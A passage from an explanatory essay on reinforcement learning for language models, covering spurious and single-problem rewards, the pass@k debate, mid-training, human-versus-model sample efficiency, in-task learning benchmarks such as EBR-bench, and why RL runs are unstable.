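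Much of the gain didn't depend on the reward. The training also included a small bonus for more varied output (entropy). When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only this bonus, the model still reached 63.4% on MATH500. When they changed the sail problem's answer to 929725, which the model never produced, it reached 64.4%. About 70% of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains, from one problem or from the full set, to the model learning the expected answer format, though the sail problem brought a clear improvement beyond that.

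The effect was also much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average score rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on the sail problem and to 19.8% after training on all 1,209. One problem again did nearly as well as the whole set, but neither helped much. The later study *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

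### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the training problems but corrupted the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
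| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. In other model families, the results were different. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the corrupted rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were accurate.

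Shao, Li and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before any RL, it did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 61% of the solutions with code and in a much smaller share of those without. Under every corrupted reward, the share of solutions with code rose to around 90% or more. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

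Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits even though the advantages average out to zero. The proposed cause is clipping, GRPO's rule against moving a token's probability too far in one direction. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it because no probability exceeds 100%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and over many updates the model drifts toward what it already tends to do. With clipping switched off, performance in the random-reward runs rose or fell by chance. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

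The 21 points may overstate the effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported RL gains, including these, start from baselines measured too low, because the untrained model does better with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao, Li and colleagues themselves found the model so sensitive to prompts that irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score. Qwen models may also have memorized some of the test questions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) contend. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were too new to be in the training data, the weak and corrupted rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

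The experiment supports only part of Millidge's hypothesis. It is strong evidence that the base model needed just a small change to score much better. But coin-flip rewards are all noise, so a high signal-to-noise ratio can't be why the score rose. A fast gain in a Qwen model is poor evidence that the model learned anything from its rewards.

### What the base model can do in many attempts

If RL mostly strengthens existing habits, a base model should be able to match its RL-trained version given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using pass@k. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, and other Qwen-based models on programming and visual problems.

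The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On one of these tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

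Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no new ones. The finding about pass@k is solid for these models, but inferring ability from pass@k requires caution.

The base model may have solved some problems by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems on which its pass rate was below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five problems out of six. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck, showed the same crossover. Guessing alone therefore doesn't explain the result, although the manual checks covered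 few problems.

A more basic problem is that pass@k counts a solution found once in a thousand attempts as something the model can already do. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. Under pass@1024, the base model would probably count as already having this ability, but for anyone who can't check a thousand attempts, the trained model can do something the base model couldn't. Pass@k also can't establish that an ability is absent, since a model with a 0.1% pass rate has about a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

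The fall in pass@k at large *k* also has a fairly mundane cause. Tajwar and colleagues write the logarithm of the pass rate *p* as a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that *k* attempts all fail, so each term corresponds to a different pass@k. Standard RL optimizes only the first term, which raises pass@1, and its objective includes nothing to keep pass@256 from falling. The reweighting by Plyusov and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% with the same number of rollouts. Part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured therefore comes from the particular algorithms used, and better ones could reduce it.

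Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined what RL had changed in a model's solutions. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version that they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised the pass rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 per solution, and the pass rate reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

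Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to raise its pass rate substantially, to 13.2%. The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. Using the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. A sampling method that favors whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability helped a little on MATH-500 and not at all on AIME.

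These results fit the idea of a short move very well. They don't fit the simplest version of the claim that RL only makes a model's most likely answers more frequent, because the useful changes came at points where the base model gave a higher probability to something else. The hybrid also kept much of the base model's variety, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model.

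### Longer training and new combinations

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply in *ProRL* that most studies stop RL too early, and that prolonged training can uncover strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. Their clearest successes were on artificial reasoning puzzles where the base model was weak, and that weakness may matter more than the length of training. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, however, reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and the model stagnated or got worse, so the researchers turned to using more rollouts per problem.

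Another reply is that new abilities are often combinations of old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of the chains, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems, and models with up to 30 billion parameters also improved. Greater reliability on each part could account for this gain. If the parts of a chain were independent, raising the success rate on each from 74% to 89% would produce about the same change.

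*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) gives better evidence of real recombination. It studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce tree shapes they had not seen in training, though some lopsided shapes remained hard. The results in *OMEGA* (2025) are less encouraging. Its models practiced mathematical skills separately and did well on each, often scoring above 69%, but usually failed when a problem required two skills together. Their scores stayed near zero on most tests that required a new kind of strategy. These results may differ from those in *Composition-RL* because the models there had practiced combining things during training.

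None of these studies controlled what the models were trained on before RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) controlled this by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

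On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The gains were as large as 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well. This reconciles much of the earlier disagreement, since Yue and colleagues had tested models on kinds of mathematics that their pretraining covered thoroughly.

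The same study varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of very simple examples from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL on the new setting failed. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. So the base model needed some exposure to the basics, but a small amount was enough for RL to build on.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew before RL. They invented an arithmetic with relabeled digits and two types of problem, one best solved by working forward and the other by working backward. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model one or both methods from worked examples, then trained it with RL on longer problems. Models that knew only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% and never discovered the other, although it would have helped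 on many problems. Models that knew both chose between them at random at first, but learned through RL which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%.

### Raising the pass rate before RL begins

Developers can supply missing pieces by adding a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but from a narrower selection of text that resembles the later tasks, such as worked solutions or records of software agents at work. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a program using tools over many steps, so a base model may almost never complete such a task. Mid-training raises the pass rate using pretraining's much richer signal. By the earlier calculation, raising it from 0.1% to 20% increases the information in each reward about sixtyfold.

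Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared mid-training and RL at equal compute. For problems slightly beyond pretraining, pass@1 was best when most of the compute went to mid-training and a fifth to RL. For much harder problems, it was better to do some mid-training and then use most of the compute for RL, and this combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. They also cite another group's finding that Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, responded to RL about as well as stronger Qwen models. If that holds generally, Qwen and Llama differed in the experiments with one problem and with random rewards largely because of the data they were trained on before RL.

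The claim that RL only brings out abilities a model already has is therefore close to the truth for quick gains on familiar mathematics, where training on a single problem, random rewards or an opening word can produce a good part of the effect. It is too strong as a general rule, because RL has also taught models to solve longer problems that their base versions almost never solved, and when to use which method. In the controlled experiments, it did so only with operations and methods the models had already met. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from runs far smaller than those of the leading companies, so it can't rule out that much larger runs produce new methods.

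Whether RL's inefficiency is a problem therefore depends on how much the model has to change. If pretraining or mid-training has brought it close to the desired behavior, a few thousand bits may be enough, and Ord's ratio of bits per token is a poor guide to how quickly RL will work. The ratio matters a great deal when the model lacks the skills or knowledge it needs, and in practice developers then go back to training it to predict text.

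## Do people learn from far less experience than models do?

Pretraining may give a model more information per token than RL does, but it uses more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that AI companies have made little clear progress on sample efficiency in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data. He counts RL as a source of such data, since it uses compute to find good rollouts and then trains the model on them.

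His comparisons with people use several different units:

| What is learned | Unit | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | Words or tokens | About 200 million by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions |
| Driving a car | Hours | About 20 | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times a teenager's whole life |
| Controlling a robot | Hours | A few | Millions, and still not enough for open-ended tasks |
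| Solving a textbook problem | Attempts at that problem | One or two | Hundreds to thousands |

The language figure holds up. A person awake 16 hours a day for 18 years has about 105,000 waking hours, and at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour would hear or read 210 million words. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times as many. Patel's ratio of close to a million requires a model trained on around 200 trillion tokens, toward the top of his range.

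But the person and the model don't end up with the same abilities. A model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and cell biology. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply somehow", and avoids mistakes that models still make. Some of those trillions of tokens went into knowledge that no teenager has, so the gap is probably smaller than 70,000 at any level of skill that both could reach.

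The driving figure has less evidence to support it. Patel generously counts all of a teenager's 16 years as practice, which is about 93,000 waking hours. A thousand to ten thousand times that is 93 million to 930 million hours, or roughly 3 to 28 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, but Patel doesn't say how much data Waymo and Tesla trained on. The standard also differs, because a company has to make a car safe with nobody at the wheel, while teenagers with 20 hours of practice are not especially safe drivers.

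The last row is the only one about RL, and the number of attempts per problem varies widely between runs. If R1-Zero used all of DeepSeek's 80,000 questions, its 5.3 million rollouts average about 66 per question. The 13-parameter experiment used 12 per problem, and the run on the sail problem used 1.9 million. Patel's range is therefore too high for some ordinary runs, though even 12 attempts are more than most students make. A student who fails can also read the worked solution or ask a teacher, whereas the model is told only whether it passed.

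Patel puts as much weight on human-made data. He points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, companies that hire experts to produce training material. The jobs involve turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting securities filings, or writing template market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. He says the industry that employs them earns billions of dollars a year. His complaint is fair for office work, where a program can't easily check the result, but less so for mathematics, where R1-Zero needed no human-written solutions.

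Patel also infers the importance of data from how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI had found that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that a competitor can collect a leading model's outputs and train on them, but can't copy its training tricks that way. This argument is suggestive at best, because published research and departing employees also spread training tricks.

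### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

Billions of years of evolution may have given newborns something like pretraining, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high. The genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it needs only two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes in total, and it has to describe the whole body, not just the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for the frontier, takes up nearly 7,000 times as much space even at one byte per parameter.

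So people can't inherit anything like a trained model's parameters, but they could inherit an excellent way of learning, which needs little space. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model it produces, and code for a better method might be just as short. Patel accepts this. He thinks evolution found the right settings and loss functions (the quantities that learning tries to reduce), and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime. On this view, evolution explains why people learn from so little experience, but models still need far more.

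Patel's other reply is that even if the trillions of tokens used in pretraining only make up for evolution, a pretrained model still seems to need something like a hundred professors when a company wants to train a new skill into it. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less teaching.

Sutskever grants that evolution may have prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for many millions of years. This weakens the driving comparison, since he thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. He suspects that part of this method is a robust sense of how well they are doing,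 which lets a learner driver correct mistakes without a teacher.

The argument from recency is good but incomplete. People don't inherit algebra, but a student may learn it using much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects, planning a route or following a chain of causes. Fast learning in a new subject could come from a better learning method, from inherited abilities that happen to be useful there, or from both.

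Others object that Patel counts only words, when children also see, hear and touch things. He estimates that including the senses would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek-V3's training data would be only about 150 times as large as a person's. But 100 billion tokens is about 260 for every waking second, and there is no obvious way to convert what a person sees into an equivalent number of words. The count depends on how finely one divides up a visual scene.

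Patel answers that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, though he offers no measurement of this. The first point shows that a person can do without sight or without hearing, but not without all the senses. A blind child still learns about space and objects by touching things and moving around.

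The objection about size can be worked out with a formula. Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a scaling law along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss *L*, here its average surprise at the next token, from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

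$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

*E* is the unpredictability that no amount of training removes, and *A* and *B* are constants. The middle term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for having limited data.

Suppose a company has divided its compute between parameters and data in the best possible way. Shifting a little compute from one to the other then makes no difference to the loss, which requires 0.34 times the parameter penalty to equal 0.28 times the data penalty. The parameter penalty is therefore about 0.82 times the data penalty. In an infinitely large model, the parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. If *D*′ is the amount of data that the infinite model needs, then

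$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only 8.5, consistent with Patel's "factor of ~10". A model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by Patel's count, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is too strong. *A* and *B* cancel out, but the saving depends heavily on the exponents. If both were 0.1, it would be 1,024-fold. The saving also depends on the starting point. Companies often train a model on more text than this optimum because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the best amount of text for its size, infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29.

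With exponents near the measured ones, making a model larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about ten, perhaps thirty, but models train on tens of thousands of times more language than people encounter. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula supports this for models built and trained in the usual way, but it describes only how well they predict text, and it can't be used to estimate how much data a different learning method would need.

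### From weeks of Atari to two hours

Better methods have closed a gap like this before, on a much smaller problem. DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned Atari games from the screen and the score by playing each one for about 38 days of game time. The professional tester who provided the human scores had practiced each game for about two hours. EfficientZero, published in 2021, also played each game for about two hours. Its median score across 26 games was 109% of the human score, with about a five-hundredth of DQN's experience.

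EfficientZero got more from each moment of play by learning to predict the results of its moves. It planned by searching through these predictions, and it reused stored play many times to improve its estimates. This took more compute but reduced the experience it needed. It also started with random parameters, so it had no evolved abilities or earlier experience to draw on. DQN therefore needed so much data because of its method, and an RL program can learn some tasks from as little direct practice as a person.

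The result was narrow, though. A median of 109% means EfficientZero did worse than that on half the games. It also trained from scratch on each game, while a person who has learned one game with ladders and keys has a head start on another. Atari games are short and award points during play, which makes it much easier to work out which moves helped. This is much harder when a language model writes 30,000 tokens for one pass-or-fail result, and its training can't reuse old rollouts for long.

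### Learning without changing the weights

These comparisons all concern learning that changes a model's weights, or parameters. A trained model can also learn within a conversation or task from what it has read and tried so far. Its weights stay fixed, so it loses what it learned when the session ends unless it keeps notes. A model learns this way when it reads the manual for an unfamiliar programming language and then writes a program in it, without anything like Patel's hundred professors.

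On some tests, models now learn from less experience than people need. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests, built ARC-AGI-3 from unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Around 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

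Experience here means actions in the game, and the model's result depended on how much it could remember. It scored up to 99.9% when software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The games are also well defined, with fixed rules and a definite goal.

Epoch AI chose a longer and messier game for EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with practice. The game, Earthborne Rangers, is a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The benchmark uses only its first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours and offer up to 21 objectives. Models get the rules and a tool for looking up cards, and play the same segment repeatedly. They keep notes because their software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Only the last playthroughs count,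 so a model can use the earlier ones to explore.

In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over runs of 30 playthroughs of a board game, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). They stayed far below an expert who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Much of their trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allowed 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1, which allowed about eight, and random play took 3.5.

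The models also explored very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. The main choices allow 32 types of deck, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. A strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide that helped more. If a model can't make good use of an expert's notes, poor note-taking alone doesn't explain its failure to learn.

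Epoch then gave people the same task. It recruited 15 participants, two of whom dropped out, and paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to learn the game in up to ten playthroughs. The best human score was a perfect 21.

According to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. The sharp rise in scores with Astra therefore did not come mainly from better learning. Epoch banned the card in September so that the benchmark would keep testing general strategy.

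To separate learning from starting ability, Epoch compares a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Later in 2026, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, unless the setting explains the difference.

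The comparison with people is rough as well. Epoch measured people's learning by subtracting their score in the first two playthroughs from their score in the last two. People knew that their early games wouldn't count, so they may have scored lower in them and appeared to learn more than they did, although Epoch saw no one deliberately play badly. The models' results depend on how their software handles memory. Letting Claude Fable 5 keep more of the conversation before condensing it raised its score by 11.9 percentage points, while the same change lowered GPT-5.5's by 13.3. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so models might show more learning with better note-taking tools.

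Even with these doubts, going from no measurable learning to nearly human gains within months is a large change. In July, Epoch had interpreted the failure as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they trained on. It also suspected that focused training on similar games could raise scores, and outsiders can't tell whether the newer models had such training. But *EdgeBench*, from ByteDance's Seed research group, also found rapid improvement when it followed agents through long tasks in realistic settings. The speed at which models learn during a task doubled roughly every three months across model generations.

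These results change how to interpret Patel's ratios. Building the model takes trillions of tokens and millions of rollouts, and this training also gives it the ability to learn quickly from a few pages of notes. A person develops the same ability from far less experience, 200 million words. Once both are trained, though, the gap between them on an unfamiliar game can be small, and on ARC-AGI-3 it favors the model.

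### One training run, billions of uses

A company can train a model once and use it everywhere, which makes inefficient training much easier to afford. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, because a lifetime is too short for the reading and even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time. A model can take in all of that material at once, and the company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. R1-Zero's RL computing cost $202,000, which would be about a fiftieth of a cent per use over a billion uses.

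Patel thinks this covers a great deal of white-collar work, because much of what accountants, analysts and programmers do consists of common tasks. Developers can train models for those tasks in advance, and AI companies' revenue suggests that doing so is very valuable. For this kind of work, it doesn't matter much that a person would have learned from a thousandth of the data.

The argument weakens as a task gets rarer. Suppose the experts, graders and computing for a new skill cost $10 million. Training adds ten cents to each use if people use the skill 100 million times, but $10,000 if they use it a thousand times, in which case hiring someone is probably cheaper. Many jobs include tasks this rare, such as following one company's undocumented procedures or dealing with a fault that nobody has seen before. Spreading the cost also doesn't help when the experience itself is scarce, as with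 robots, or when nobody knows in advance what the model will need to learn.

Patel thinks software engineers constantly face problems far from the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make their work more valuable. Sutskever makes the related point that people lack most of the knowledge in a large model and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligence that would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

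Learning from notes could close part of this gap. A few pages may be enough to teach a model how one office files its invoices, with no new training and no need for a billion uses. It is less clear that notes can replace years of experience in a trade. According to Patel, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether models that lack human sample efficiency could do that.

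## Why are RL runs unstable and hard to reproduce?

Two RL runs with the same data and settings can end with different scores, and a run that has been improving for days can suddenly collapse, so that hardly any rollouts succeed. This brittleness in training is a different problem from that of a finished model that fails when someone rewords a question.

The problem of unstable, hard-to-reproduce RL runs is older than language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with policy-gradient methods. They ran one algorithm ten times on a running task, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked statistically as if they came from different algorithms. Implementation also affected the results. With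 a small network, Proximal Policy Optimization beat an older method by about 2,200 points to 1,900, but with a larger network it scored about −1,200 and lost badly. Three published versions of the older method scored roughly 1,900, 800 and 200 on the same task. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

### Two programs, one model

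RL for language models has an additional problem because developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both programs load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the number format. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, covers a wide range of numbers, but coarsely. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. If the two programs compute 1.0038 and 1.0040 for the same intermediate value, BF16 rounds these to 1 and 1.0078, which makes the difference almost 40 times larger. FP16 rounds both to 1.0039, which removes the difference.

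Small differences compound because the probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the updating program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher, it would give a 10,000-token rollout a probability about 22,000 times as high (1.001<sup>10,000</sup>). Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are random and about 1% per token, the two programs' probabilities for a rollout will typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 after 10,000 tokens and 7.4 after 40,000.

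This makes learning off-policy even when the rollouts are brand new. The standard correction is to multiply each rollout's update by an importance weight:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t)}$$

Here *π*<sub>train</sub> and *π*<sub>gen</sub> are the probabilities that the updating and generating programs give to token *y<sub>t</sub>*, and *T* is the number of tokens. A rollout counts double if the updating program gives it twice the probability that the generating program does. This weighting removes the error exactly on average, but a few rollouts with huge weights can dominate a batch. With random errors of 1% per token, 1,000 weighted rollouts of 10,000 tokens give an estimate about as precise as 370 unweighted ones would. At 40,000 tokens, the equivalent number falls to about 18. Developers therefore cap the weights, discard the extreme ones, or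 weight each token separately, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the error.

To compare these corrections, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them in training. In BF16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the token weights only delayed the collapse, with peaks of 82% and 88%. Weighting whole rollouts and discarding those with extreme weights kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%. Switching both programs to FP16 cut the mismatch over whole rollouts by a factor of about 24, and a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%.

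The RL algorithms in the comparison performed almost identically in FP16, so some of the published advantages of one over another may come from how well each tolerates rounding errors.

FP16 does not fully fix the mismatch between training and inference. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, and the two programs then disagree by far more than a rounding error. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three such models, each with three seeds. The smallest averaged 31.0% over five mathematics tests, both with no correction and with FP16. Exact weights on each token raised the average to 32.5%. Their own rule, which caps a token's weight more tightly when the model is more confident,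 reached 34.8%. An existing method reached 34.2%, and the difference between the two is about the size of the variation between seeds. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 helped a larger model of this type, so its value seems to depend on the model and the task.

Yu and colleagues' failed variants show how a small change can ruin a run. When they replaced their rule with a fixed cap of 1.13, which affected a similar share of tokens, the average fell to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. In June 2026, *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* still described abrupt, unpredictable collapses as a persistent and costly problem.

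### Old rollouts

Stale rollouts cause the same kind of error, because an earlier version of the model gave each token a different probability. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how stale rollouts can get before training becomes unstable. They updated the rollout generator's copy of the model every *S* training updates and varied both *S* and the learning rate, mostly on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/*S*, so doubling *S* roughly halved it. This makes sense if instability depends on how much the model has changed since it generated the rollouts.

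Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate *η*. A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. For example, if a run collapses after 500 updates, the same run at half the learning rate may still collapse after 1,000. A researcher who stops it at 800, while rewards are still rising, would wrongly report that the problem is fixed.

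These runs used plain GRPO, which doesn't correct for staleness, and corrections help a good deal. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16, the method in *GAC* (2026) averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning tests, against 53.8% with fresh rollouts, while other corrections scored four to five points lower. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the two programs also grows with staleness, so its method limits updates more tightly on tokens from older rollouts.

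Developers can also discard rollouts that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) studies such limits, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting the updating program run at most eight steps ahead. But *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that discarding late rollouts can favor short answers, because long rollouts finish last. This bias is undesirable if hard problems need long reasoning.

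*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models with up to 3 billion parameters, reusing each batch for several updates slightly raised accuracy but made training less stable than a single update per batch. Millidge suspects that language models tolerate old rollouts so much worse than programs trained to play Atari games did because pretraining has tuned language models so finely that almost any biased update makes them worse.

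### Loss of variety

Even fresh, accurately weighted rollouts can stop being useful if they are all alike. RL tends to reduce a model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Researchers call a fall to very low entropy "entropy collapse". If a model almost always takes the same approach to a problem, a group of eight rollouts will rarely include a different approach for RL to compare it with.

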